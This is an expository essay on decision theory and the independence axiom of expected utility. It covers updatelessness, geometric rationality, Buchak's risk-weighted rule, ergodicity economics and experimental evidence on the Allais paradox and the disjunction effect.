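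Choosing once and for all also has a surprising effect on the example chooser. In the two-scale model from earlier, this chooser values $5 million at 1, and $1 million at 0.95 if it is certain but 0.85 as a prize in a gamble. Suppose they must choose a policy before learning whether they will face the choice between 1A and 1B or the choice between 2A and 2B, which are equally likely.

| Policy | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Value |
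|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 2A | 0 | 75% | 0.6375 |
| 1A and 2B | 22.5% | 50% | 0.65 |
| 1B and 2A | 45% | 25% | 0.6625 |
| 1B and 2B | 67.5% | 0 | 0.675 |

The best policy takes B both times. From this starting point a million dollars is never certain, so the extra value of certainty never counts, and the chooser behaves like someone who maximizes expected utility. People who violate independence for other reasons might still violate it. But anyone who hopes that updatelessness will justify a preference for certainty has to explain why the policy should start when someone offers a sure million rather than the day before.

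Martín Soto, who has studied updatelessness with Abram Demski, raises a related problem with the agent's prior, or starting probabilities. Soto agrees that an agent should be updateless if it wants only to maximize expected value under a fixed prior. Such an agent can still learn, because its policy can make its acts depend on new information. This dependence can harm the agent as well as help it, since other agents may exploit it. The agent has to decide in advance when to allow it, and no rule for deciding this works whatever the agent believes. Agents with different priors may therefore commit to policies that clash. Soto also doubts that any prior could account for everything relevant in a complex world, and suspects that updateless agents might do worse on average for this reason.

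A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* describes No-mega, a rival of Omega who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega, and nothing to anyone who would pay. Suppose a person will meet No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise. Before they meet either, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 - r) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth r × $10,000. Paying is better only if r is below about 33%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should therefore refuse to pay Omega, even once they are sure they have met Omega.

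## Decision rules built without independence

Someone who gives up independence still needs a way to rank lotteries. If their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, some formula will assign numbers that match their ranking, but these three axioms allow almost any formula. *On The Independence Axiom* lists several that economists reached by relaxing independence, and takes their number as a sign that the axiom is too strong. Thornley objected in a comment that the best known of them, such as prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describe how people choose and don't recommend how to choose. The rules below have defenders who consider them rational.

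### A couple choosing a city

Garrabrant imagines a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob cares more, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston. But Bob may get a job in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80% chance of getting the job, and they will find out next week. They decide to move to California if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob already has a good chance of getting what he most wants, so they think Alice should have her way otherwise.

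This plan violates independence. Both plans include an 80% chance of California, so a couple who prefer Boston to Atlanta should also prefer Boston as the fallback.

Garrabrant calls the rule behind their choice geometric rationality. Each party has a utility function with values from 0 to 1. To value a lottery, we calculate its expected utility for each party and take the geometric mean of the results. If the parties count equally, this ranks lotteries by the product

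V(L) = (Alice's expected utility of L) × (Bob's expected utility of L)

Suppose Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 1, 0.4 and 0.4, and Bob's are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.437 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.368 |

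With these numbers, any chance of the job above one in twelve is enough to change the fallback from Boston to Atlanta.

If there is only one utility function, the rule reduces to expected utility. With two, the formula multiplies probabilities together, so the value of a lottery is no longer an average of the values of its outcomes. The couple can prefer a gamble to each of its possible outcomes. If California were not an option, a fair coin toss between Atlanta and Boston would have an expected utility of 0.7 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. The product is 0.28, which is higher than the product for either city.

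Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers them a move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they considered only what could still happen, they would compare 0.24 with 0.20 and pay. They refuse because Bob has already had his chance at California. Garrabrant thinks they should choose Atlanta even if they hadn't discussed a fallback before Bob failed to get the job, because it is what they would have planned.

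The couple have a strong reason to stick to whole plans, because both can end up worse off if they reapply the rule after each observation. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two restaurants has a free table. One is worth 1 to Alice and 0.2 to Bob, and the other is worth 0.2 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Dinner at home is worth 0.5 to each of them. Once they know which restaurant has a table, the product of their utilities is 0.2 for going out and 0.25 for staying in, so they always stay in. If they had agreed beforehand to go out either way, each would have had an expected utility of 0.6.

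### Replies to Alice and Bob

Letting the couple's utility depend on whether the job offer came is not enough to fit their choices with a single utility function. It would make Atlanta without an offer a different outcome from Atlanta with one, but the couple has no offer both when California was never an option and when Bob failed to get the job. To distinguish these two cases, the outcomes would have to record that Bob once had an 80% chance of getting the job. That leads back to the impossible lotteries mentioned earlier, such as one that guarantees the outcome "Atlanta, after an 80% chance of California".

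Another reply is that Alice and Bob have preferences but the couple doesn't. On this view, the product is a procedure for settling disagreements, so it need not satisfy axioms about a rational person. Critics cite a theorem Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. If each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With equal weights, Atlanta gets 1.2 and Boston 1.0. Boston gets the higher total only if Bob's utility counts more than 1.5 times as much as Alice's. Whatever the weights, the chance of California doesn't change the couple's choice between the two cities.

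Garrabrant answers by asking why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't. A single person may also want conflicting things, such as living near family and doing interesting work, and may want to be fair to each want. The challenge is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people should treat their own wants as parties owed fairness.

Garrabrant's rule is also fair in a peculiar way, because it counts Bob's chance as a benefit to him even if it brings him nothing. If the job falls through, Bob loses California and then has to move to the city he likes least. A couple who cared about how things turned out would be more inclined to make it up to him.

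Another problem is that the product depends on where each utility scale has its zero, which nobody can learn from choices between lotteries. If Alice's utilities were instead 1, 0.7 and 0.7, she would make the same choices on her own. But the fallback to Boston would have a product of 0.644, against 0.638 for Atlanta, so the couple would choose Boston. Bargaining theory, which also uses products, sets each party's zero at what they would get if they failed to agree. A marriage may have such a point, but it's hard to see what it would be for one person's wish to live near family.

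Critics also point out that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, which might leave both of them better off than moving to Atlanta. Garrabrant chose a large decision so that nobody could easily compensate for it with money.

Wei Dai had earlier described a similar difficulty with two AIs that want to merge instead of fighting. One wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and the other wants the same for staples. A merged AI that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a merged AI that preferred an even chance of either goal to certain success at one, but this preference violates independence. Someone replied that the two AIs could toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI with only the winner's goal. That AI would maximize expected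 utility, so only the agreement to toss the coin would need a different rule.

### One treat and two children

Machina's example of a mother with one treat for two children is a simpler case of the same rule. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it and the other child gets 0. If she gives it to either child outright, the product of their expected utilities is 0. If she tosses a coin, each child has an expected utility of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. She would keep tossing forever if she applied the rule again after each toss, but a second toss doesn't increase the product when she applies the rule to her whole plan.

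*On The Independence Axiom* summarizes a defence of independence that Academian, a LessWrong user, made in 2010 using the example of a parent who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a car. In the theorem, calling the parent indifferent between the toss and simply choosing means only that they wouldn't give up any probability of something important to have the toss. They may still like the toss better in a weaker sense.

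That seems right for many parents, but the product rule implies a much stronger preference for the toss. Under this rule, the mother would choose a toss even with a 50% risk that nobody got the treat, because 0.25 × 0.25 is more than 0. Few parents would go that far, so the example supports a mild preference for fairness better than it supports the formula.

Bradley and Stefánsson let people value chances in their own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they extend Jeffrey's theory, which ranks propositions, to include propositions about chances, such as "the chance that I get $100 is 0.5". Someone can then care what the chance was, even given that they got the $100. The mother can therefore know who won, assign probability zero to the losing child having won, and still value the fact that this child once had a fair chance.

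In another version, they include propositions about what would have happened otherwise. A person who gets nothing might mind less if no other choice would have guaranteed them anything. This fits the example chooser, who prefers a sure million (1A) to 1B but prefers 2B to 2A. In Bradley and Stefánsson's theory, such people still maximize expected desirability. They condition on what they observe and still care about alternatives that did not occur, which is direct evidence against the idea that conditioning requires people to stop caring about them. The drawback, as with all richer descriptions of outcomes, is that somebody has to judge which of these concerns are reasonable.

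### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Allais proposed one of the earliest rivals to expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added a measure of riskiness based on how widely the results are spread (the standard deviation) and how lopsided the spread is. Simple versions of this idea give odd results. If we subtract half the standard deviation from the expected utility, a 10% chance of gaining 1 unit, with nothing to lose, is worth 0.1 - 0.5 × 0.3 = -0.05, less than having no chance at all.

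The philosopher Lara Buchak avoids this problem with a rule called risk-weighted expected utility, which builds up the value of a lottery from its worst outcome. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ. Start with the utility of x₁, because the chooser is sure to do at least that well. Then add each further improvement, weighted according to the probability of getting at least that much:

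REU = u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂) × (u(x₂) - u(x₁)) + … + r(chance of xₙ) × (u(xₙ) - u(xₙ₋₁))

The risk function r turns probabilities into weights. It never falls as the probability rises, and goes from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person's function gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) uses the square root as an example of the opposite attitude. With that function, a 25% chance gets a weight of one half.

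The rule fits the example chooser if r(p) = p/(2 - p) and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 0.85 and 1:

- 1A: 0.85
- 1B: r(0.9) × 1 = 0.9/1.1, or about 0.818
- 2A: r(0.5) × 0.85 = 0.85/3, or about 0.283
- 2B: r(0.45) × 1 = 0.45/1.55, or about 0.290

Giving up certainty for a 90% chance reduces the weight by 18%. Going from a 50% to a 45% chance reduces it by only 13%, so the bigger prize is worth the extra risk there.

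Unlike the two-scale model, this rule never ranks a lottery lower when its prizes improve. The two-scale chooser turned down an even chance of $1 million or $5 million for a sure $1 million. Under this rule, the gamble is worth 0.85 + 0.15/3 = 0.90, so the chooser takes it. Someone can therefore violate independence without choosing options that are worse whatever happens.

Suppose that heads pays $1 million instead of nothing, whichever way the chooser has set the switch. "1A if tails" now guarantees $1 million and is worth 0.85, while "1B if tails" leaves a 5% risk of getting nothing and is worth about 0.813. The chooser preferred 1B when heads paid nothing but now prefers 1A, which violates independence because the change affected both plans equally. The preference reverses because losing with 1B used to be no worse than seeing heads but is now the worst result. Under Buchak's axioms,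 a preference is guaranteed to survive a change in a shared outcome only if the change preserves the order of the possibilities from worst to best.

### Why Buchak considers this rational

*Risk and Rationality*, a review that shares its title with Buchak's 2013 book, describes three responses to Allais's puzzle: reject expected utility theory, call the usual preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the theory. Buchak rejects the theory. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that she is making a claim about how people should choose, and that she accepts maximizing expected utility as one rational way to do it.

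Buchak argues that a person's utilities and probabilities don't settle what they should prefer. Utilities measure how good each outcome is, and probabilities measure how likely it is. The person still has to decide how much a gain in the better possibilities should count against a loss in the worse ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak compares this decision to distributing benefits fairly among one's possible future selves. Someone may care more about the selves who do badly, as a government may care more about its poorest citizens.

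The comparison makes the preference easier to understand, but it invites Samuelson's objection. Poor citizens can complain about a policy that helps only the rich because both groups exist, whereas only one of a person's possible selves will ever exist, so no self has to live alongside a luckier one.

After the coin lands tails, the formula gives 0.85 to 1A and 0.818 to 1B, so a chooser who applies it again at that point abandons the plan "1B if tails". The encyclopedia calls inconsistency over time the most widely discussed worry about rules of this kind. Another worry is that people who follow them will turn down free information. A sophisticated chooser would accept a drop in their chance of $5 million from 45% to about 44.2% to avoid learning how the coin landed. Resolute choice avoids both problems, but the formula doesn't require it.

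Choosing a policy earlier doesn't support the example chooser's preferences either. Suppose again that the chooser must choose a policy before learning which of the two choices they will face, and that each is equally likely.

| Policy | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|
| 1A and 2A | 0.510 |
| 1A and 2B | 0.502 |
| 1B and 2A | 0.501 |
| 1B and 2B | 0.509 |

The best policy is to take A both times, and the usual pattern of 1A and 2B does worse than either consistent policy. The two-scale chooser settled on B both times, but neither chooser keeps the pattern its rule was meant to explain.

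The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a related problem. A million dollars isn't a final outcome, because nobody knows how the rest of their life will go. Suppose luck in later life is equally likely to raise or lower the chooser's utility by 0.5, whatever prize they win. 1A then gives 0.35 or 1.35, so its outcome is no longer certain. Under the same weighting, 1A is worth 0.683 and 1B is worth 0.695. The chooser now prefers 1B to 1A and still prefers 2B to 2A. The added luck makes no difference to the choices of someone who maximizes expected utility, because it averages out.

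In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to Thoma and Weisberg, and to James Joyce on betting arguments. Changing the numbers can restore the pattern. If r(p) = p² and $1 million has a utility of 0.86, the chooser again prefers 1A and 2B when later luck is included, but prefers 1A and 2A when it is left out. So the rule can describe these preferences at either level of detail, but its weights depend on how much of life the outcomes include. This makes it hard to treat the risk function as a person's settled attitude to risk.

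### Maximizing growth

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues criticize expected utility for a different reason, arguing that an average over possible outcomes may have little to do with what happens to one person over time. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) use a bet on a fair coin that raises the gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The bet multiplies wealth by an average of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round.

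The difference grows quickly. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,150, but the median player ends up with 52 cents and only about one in seven finishes ahead. A few very lucky players account for the high average.

Peters and his colleagues call their approach ergodicity economics. A quantity is ergodic, in their usage, if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time in a single case. Wealth in this bet isn't ergodic, so they look for a transformation v(x) of wealth x whose average change per round is the same across parallel cases as over time. They then choose the option with the highest average change in v. The transformation is wealth itself when bets add or subtract fixed amounts, and the logarithm of wealth when bets multiply it.

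With the logarithm, the gambler refuses to bet everything on the coin but would bet a quarter of their wealth each round. One head and one tail together then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published this way of sizing bets in 1956.

Peters and Adamou prove that maximizing expected utility also maximizes long-run growth when the person's utility function is v. They treat this as an explanation of where utility functions come from. Someone who refuses the coin bet may look averse to risk but may just want their money to grow. The same person could accept a repeated bet that wins $50 or loses $40 each time, however much they own.

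Learning the results of past rounds doesn't change the best plan. After a win or a loss, the gambler should still bet a quarter of what they have. Choosing afresh therefore gives the same result as following the original plan, so the gambler doesn't need to be resolute.

### Expected log utility under another name

Several critics object that the theory only rediscovers expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two for an investor who divides their money between stocks and a safe asset. Maximizing growth means putting the following share into stocks:

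(expected return on stocks - safe return) / (volatility of stocks)²

A common family of utility functions gives the same formula divided by a number that measures risk aversion. That number is 1 for logarithmic utility. If stocks return 8% a year with a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, a growth maximizer puts 150% of their wealth into stocks, borrowing the extra 50%. An investor whose risk aversion is 3 puts in only half their wealth. Expected utility theory allows both choices, but the growth rule allows only the first.

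The objection is right about bets that multiply wealth but not about bets that add or subtract fixed amounts. Suppose someone with $1,000 has an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. Under the growth rule for fixed amounts, they would accept the bet because it gains an average of $50 a round. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse it, because an even chance of ending with $1,600 or $500 is worth about $894 to them, less than the $1,000 they already have.

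In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, a critic of the growth rule replied that the two rules agree closely when the bets are small compared with the person's wealth. Under both, the person would accept an even chance of winning $6 or losing $5. Accepting large bets exposes the person to ruin, which is a poor way to make wealth grow, so the rules differ mainly where the growth rule gives worse advice.

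### Whether growth maximizers violate independence

*On The Independence Axiom* claims that someone's preference between two options can depend on a part the options share, because how they value a gamble depends on the whole process it belongs to. Suppose someone chooses between keeping $100 and taking an even chance of $150 or $60, and each option is mixed with the same third lottery. According to the essay, if the third lottery makes the whole process multiplicative, they should compare the average logarithms of the payoffs and keep the $100. If it makes the process additive, they should compare the average payoffs in dollars and gamble.

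Within one kind of process, this can't happen. The essay gives the growth rate of a repeated bet as

p × log(1 + f) + (1-p) × log(1 - f)

where p is the chance of winning and f is the share of wealth at stake. It calls this formula concave in p, and uses the supposed curve to explain why people dislike bets with unknown probabilities. But the formula is a straight line in p. For any fixed stake, being unsure about p makes no difference to the expected growth rate. A value that is linear in the probabilities also satisfies independence.

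The essay's example therefore depends on mixing different kinds of process, for which the theory gives little guidance. In the independence axiom, a single chance event determines which branch the chooser gets. If the branches are two processes that go on forever, the long-run growth rate depends on the outcome of that event. Peters and Adamou require a growth rate that is the same for every outcome, so their theorem doesn't provide a v for the mixture.

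Their more basic criterion is to choose the process that is almost certain to leave the person richer after enough time. By this standard, growth of 5% a year is better than growth of 4%. But if a coin flip decides whether the person gets the chosen rate or only 2%, and the same flip applies to both options, choosing 5% leaves the person richer than choosing 4% half the time and equally rich the other half. Neither choice is almost certain to leave the person richer, so the criterion doesn't rank the two mixtures. This violates independence as defined here, but doesn't reverse any preference.

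The criterion also violates completeness. It can't rank a sure 4% against a single toss between 6% and 1%, because neither is almost certain to come out ahead. It can't rank a sure 3% against that toss either. Treating both cases as ties would violate transitivity, because 4% is better than 3%.

Another commenter on the essay argued for incompleteness by comparing a bet that adds fixed amounts with one that multiplies wealth, since no single transformation suits both. This example is less convincing because, if the multiplying bet has a positive growth rate, it will almost certainly overtake the other in the end, so the basic criterion ranks it higher.

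*Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) gives another axiomatic treatment, in which growth maximizers satisfy a condition called independence. It assumes that anyone who prefers one investment to another also prefers it when each is combined with the same third investment. Lawson combines investments by dividing money between them, so they all pay out, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's mixtures pick one at random. The result therefore doesn't show whether growth maximizers satisfy their axiom.

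### Payments at uncertain times

The best case for a real reversal comes from payments that arrive at uncertain times. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) shows that no utility function of wealth alone can reproduce the growth ranking of such payments. Suppose someone repeatedly receives $100 after either one month or three, with equal chances. The two monthly rates, $100 and $33.33, average $66.67, but in the long run the person receives $100 every two months on average, or $50 a month. Because the uncertainty is in the timing, transforming the amounts doesn't remove the difference.

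This kind of repetition can lead someone to violate independence outright. Imagine a contractor who takes the same kind of contract again and again:

- Contract A pays $5,000 after one month, or $5,000 a month.
- Contract B pays $15,000 after four months, or $3,750 a month.
- Contract C takes five months and pays nothing, because the client goes bankrupt.

The contractor prefers A to B. Suppose half of all contracts turn out to be C. If the other half are A, the contractor earns an average of $2,500 every three months, or about $833 a month. If the other half are B, the contractor earns an average of $7,500 every four and a half months, or about $1,667 a month. The contractor now prefers B, so adding the same chance of C to both options has reversed their preference.

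The reversal is sensible, because time is worth less to a contractor who often works for nothing. B takes three months longer than A but pays $10,000 more, which is worthwhile if the contractor earns an average of $1,667 a month but not if the average is $5,000.

But "$5,000 after one month" leaves out what the contractor does with the months that A saves. Independence holds again once the outcomes are complete, as it did for the traveller who had to buy gear before knowing the destination. If an outcome is the contractor's total earnings over a career, the contractor prefers more money, and expected utility theory can represent that. The contractor also doesn't have to stick to an unwelcome plan. On learning that the next contract won't be C, they compare the extra $10,000 with what three months of future work would usually earn, and still choose B.

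### Whether growth is worth maximizing

Even a consistent growth maximizer may be pursuing the wrong goal. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) describes someone with $10,000 who must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first always divides their wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving them with a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies their wealth by 10 each round, except for a one in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros, so they have a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million. The first process has the higher average growth rate, but almost everyone would choose the second.

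Growth maximizers can answer that the disaster would almost certainly happen if the process went on long enough. But this process lasts only three rounds, and people's lives are finite too. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which assigns enormous losses to wealth very close to zero, but expected utility theory allows other utility functions that avoid the problem.

Doctor and colleagues also reject the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory applies to a one-time choice and doesn't require the person choosing to experience the average of the possible outcomes. Peters and Adamou are right that a person who maximizes expected money in the coin bet will almost certainly lose nearly everything. But the theorem allows people to value money differently, and anyone who dislikes that prospect enough can refuse the bet without violating independence.

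People also spend their money before the long run arrives. Toda asks what the growth rule implies for someone who earns, invests and spends in youth, middle age and retirement. An economist can use expected utility, or several of its rivals, to work out how much the person should spend at each stage. Toda found no such answer in ergodicity economics, because a rule for growing wealth doesn't determine when to spend it.

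## Experiments with people

Many of these rival rules exist because people broke the independence axiom in experiments. Someone who makes Allais's choices may be rejecting reduction, abandoning a plan partway, or still caring about a branch that did not occur. They may also have made a mistake that they would correct on a second look. Economists and psychologists have tried to distinguish these explanations by varying when people choose, what they know at the time and whether they can take a choice back.

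### How common Allais's pattern is

Allais presented his 1953 choices as a thought experiment, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs instead of $1 million and $5 million. The Allais pattern is to take the sure prize in the first choice and the 10% chance of the bigger prize in the second. The reverse pattern, gambling in the first choice and taking the safer option in the second, also violates independence.

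Early experimenters changed the francs to dollars and asked people what they would do, without paying them. By the end of the 1980s, most researchers considered the Allais pattern robust. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that it is fragile. A preprint by Blavatskyy and colleagues covers 9,152 pairs of choices and includes two more experiments. The Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse when the prizes were hypothetical, but slightly less common than its reverse when the money was real.

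Six of the experiments show how much the results depend on the design. The economist John Conlisk ran three of them in 1989. Huck and Müller ran two with a representative sample of the Dutch population, and Baillon and colleagues ran the other with small real prizes.

| Experiment | People | Top prize in 2010 dollars | Satisfied independence | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
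| Conlisk, standard version | 236 | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, described in stages | 212 | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Conlisk, pilot | 49 | $44, real | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller, large prizes | 401 | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, small prizes | 524 | $28, real | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Baillon and colleagues | 155 | $23, real | 41% | 3% | 56% |

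In Huck and Müller's sample, the size of the prizes mattered more than whether they were real. With small prizes, 15% of people showed the Allais pattern when the money was hypothetical and 19% when it was real. Across all the experiments, though, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that hypothetical prizes raise the pattern's frequency by about ten percentage points.

No experimenter can afford to pay out millions. The largest real prize in these experiments was worth about $1,700. Of the 99 people who had a chance at it, 23% showed the Allais pattern and 13% its reverse. So nobody knows whether people who say they would take a sure million would do so if the offer were real.

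The numbers Allais picked also help produce his result. Compared with the sure 100 million, his gamble moves ten percentage points of probability to the top prize and only one to winning nothing. In the second choice, people therefore compare an 11% chance with a 10% chance, which look nearly the same, and choose the bigger prize. When experimenters divide the probability more evenly between the top prize and winning nothing, the reverse pattern often becomes the more common violation, as Baillon and colleagues found.

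The reverse pattern is hard to explain if people value certainty in itself. People who show this pattern turn down a sure prize, but choose the safer option when neither option is certain. The two-scale model, which gives a prize extra value when it is certain, predicts the opposite.

Stecher and two co-authors (2020) propose that people dislike receiving nothing, and report that their laboratory evidence for a taste for certainty is "weak to nonexistent". The choice between 1A and 1B can't separate the two explanations, because 1A is both the only certain option and the only one that can't leave the chooser with nothing. Strongly disliking that outcome would lower its utility, which independence allows. People would violate independence if they counted the possibility of getting nothing against a lottery by more than its probability justifies.

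Allais's paper contained a second kind of example, which economists now call the common-ratio effect. The earlier choices between $3,000 and $4,000 are of this kind, as are 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) reexamined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that this effect also depends systematically on how experimenters design the choices.

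### Choosing before and after chance has moved

Conlisk's staged version is the most relevant to the dispute about observation. He kept the final probabilities the same but described each option as a sequence of draws. The frequency of the Allais pattern fell from 44% to 11%, although nobody saw the result of a draw before choosing.

People respect independence more when they can see the branch that the options share. This could mean that they reject reduction, and so value a lottery in stages differently from a single-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. It could also mean that they misjudge long lists of probabilities and do better when the stages show which parts the options share. Blavatskyy and colleagues favour the second explanation, and point out that describing chances as frequencies has a similar effect.

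Kahneman and Tversky had found something similar in the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory. They asked 95 people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure prize. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. They then described a two-stage game to 141 people. The game had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Anyone who reached the second stage would receive either a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, but had to choose between them before the game began.

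The final chances are again 25% and 20%, so someone who accepts reduction should choose as they would in the one-stage version. Instead, 78% picked the 3,000, choosing as if the first stage were already over. Almost the same share picked it when there was no first stage.

Participants in this game chose before observing any outcome, when the losing branch was still the most likely one. So people can disregard a branch without first learning that it did not occur, much as Samuelson thought they should. Their choices satisfied independence in the two-stage game and violated it only when Kahneman and Tversky presented the gambles with the probabilities already multiplied.

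The choices were hypothetical, but the paper's results have generally held up well. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes a replication with more than 4,000 people in 19 countries, who answered nearly every question as the original subjects had.

Experimenters who use real money usually ask each person to make many choices and pay for one of them at random. That turns the whole session into a large decision tree, and someone who doesn't accept separability could let the other choices in the tree affect each answer. To treat each answer as a separate choice, the experimenter would have to assume some of the principles under test. *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) reports an experiment designed to use real incentives without assuming any of these principles.

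They compared people who faced the gamble as a one-shot choice, people who had to commit before the first chance event, and people who chose after it. If choices differ between the one-shot version and the prior commitment, reduction is in doubt. A difference between committing beforehand and choosing afterwards violates what they call timing independence. Etchart-Vincent uses the same comparison to test dynamic consistency. If people choose differently after surviving a risk than they would with no earlier risk, they violate separability.

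The principle that failed was timing independence. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* describes another experiment, whose three problems differed only in when the uncertainty resolved, and also concludes that people's preferences violate this principle.

This doesn't quite match Kahneman and Tversky's result. Their subjects chose almost the same way when they committed themselves beforehand as when there was no first stage, which suggests a failure of reduction. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment in which the same people went through several versions, and the level of the probabilities played an important part in violations of reduction. People who break independence may therefore not all reject the same principle.

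### A direct test of separability

Machina's defence of people who violate independence predicts that separability will fail. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) tested this with 377 people at the University of Nottingham, who chose between a sure £8 and an 80% chance of £14. Each person faced only one choice for real money.

In one group, 48 people chose straight away. The others first saw eight grey squares. Some had to click on one square, knowing that six of the eight would lose, and the rest had to click on six different squares, knowing that one would lose. Both tasks gave a 25% chance of getting through, and anyone who hit a losing square got nothing from the task. Of the 162 people who had to pick one square, 50 got through, as did 46 of the 167 who had to pick six.

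According to Machina, people who prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8 should still act on that preference after getting through, because they have borne the risk of losing. Survivors should therefore be more likely to gamble than people who chose straight away. The psychology of mood suggests that survivors should instead be more cautious, since people who feel lucky tend to protect what they have, and that those who got through six clicks should be the most cautious.

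The results supported neither prediction. About half of the people who made a choice took the gamble, and the differences between the groups were no larger than chance would explain. Survivors gambled slightly less often than people who chose straight away, contrary to Machina's prediction. Among the survivors, those who had clicked six squares gambled more often than those who had clicked one, contrary to what the mood theory predicted.

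The groups were small. Even with all 96 survivors pooled, only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more was likely to show up clearly. The common-ratio effect in Kahneman and Tversky's choices was 45 points, so an effect that large should have been visible, but a moderate one could have been missed.

*Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010, revised version) lists three earlier experiments that tested separability alongside other principles. Each found more evidence against the other principles than against separability. The main evidence against separability comes from the television show *Deal or No Deal*, where players' willingness to take risks seems to depend on their earlier luck. But players with different histories don't face the same remaining prizes, so the show can't isolate the effect of history.

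Most people who violate independence seem not to be resolute. In these experiments, they choose based on what can still happen, as Yudkowsky assumes when his example chooser pays a second penny. That makes the assumption a reasonable description of people, and Machina's account a poor one. But it doesn't show that rationality requires the assumption, because someone who abandons a plan that no longer appeals to them might still agree that they should have kept to it.

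### Not knowing, and wanting to know

Savage's businessman would buy the property whichever party won, so he buys without waiting for the election. In 1992, Tversky and the psychologist Eldar Shafir tested whether people reason this way. They asked 98 students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play it again. Of these students, 69% would play again if they had won and 59% if they had lost, but only 36% would if they didn't know the result. Most of the students who would play again both after a win and after a loss refused when they didn't know which had happened.

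Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect and suggested that people look for a reason to act. A winner can afford to risk some of the $200 and a loser wants the $100 back, but someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason.

The way people group outcomes could also explain it. Playing twice gives a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. Someone could dislike the two gambles together because of the possible $200 loss, but still accept the second once they knew the result of the first. They would then be choosing again after an observation and departing from the plan they had preferred, as the example chooser does.

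In the same paper, students imagined that they could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii just after a difficult exam. More than half would buy it if they had passed, and more than half if they had failed. If they would not learn the result until later, only 32% would buy it at once, while 61% would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. Many of them were apparently paying for information that would not change their decision, and such information has no value under expected utility theory.

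The holiday result has proved more reliable than the gamble result. Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce the gamble result in 2001. Twenty years later, Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated both problems with 890 people online and found the effect for the holiday but not for the gamble. The gamble is the closer test of the sure-thing principle, so relying on the original percentages would be unwise.

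Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa studied the sure-thing principle using problems in which a person's choice affects the payoff only in some situations, such as an auction where a bid matters only if it could win. Some people saw the standard description, and others saw one that directed them to the situations where their choice mattered. Many classic mistakes and paradoxes depended largely on which description people saw. People who broke the principle often did so because they failed to think through the relevant situations, not because they had considered the problem and wanted to take the other situations into account.

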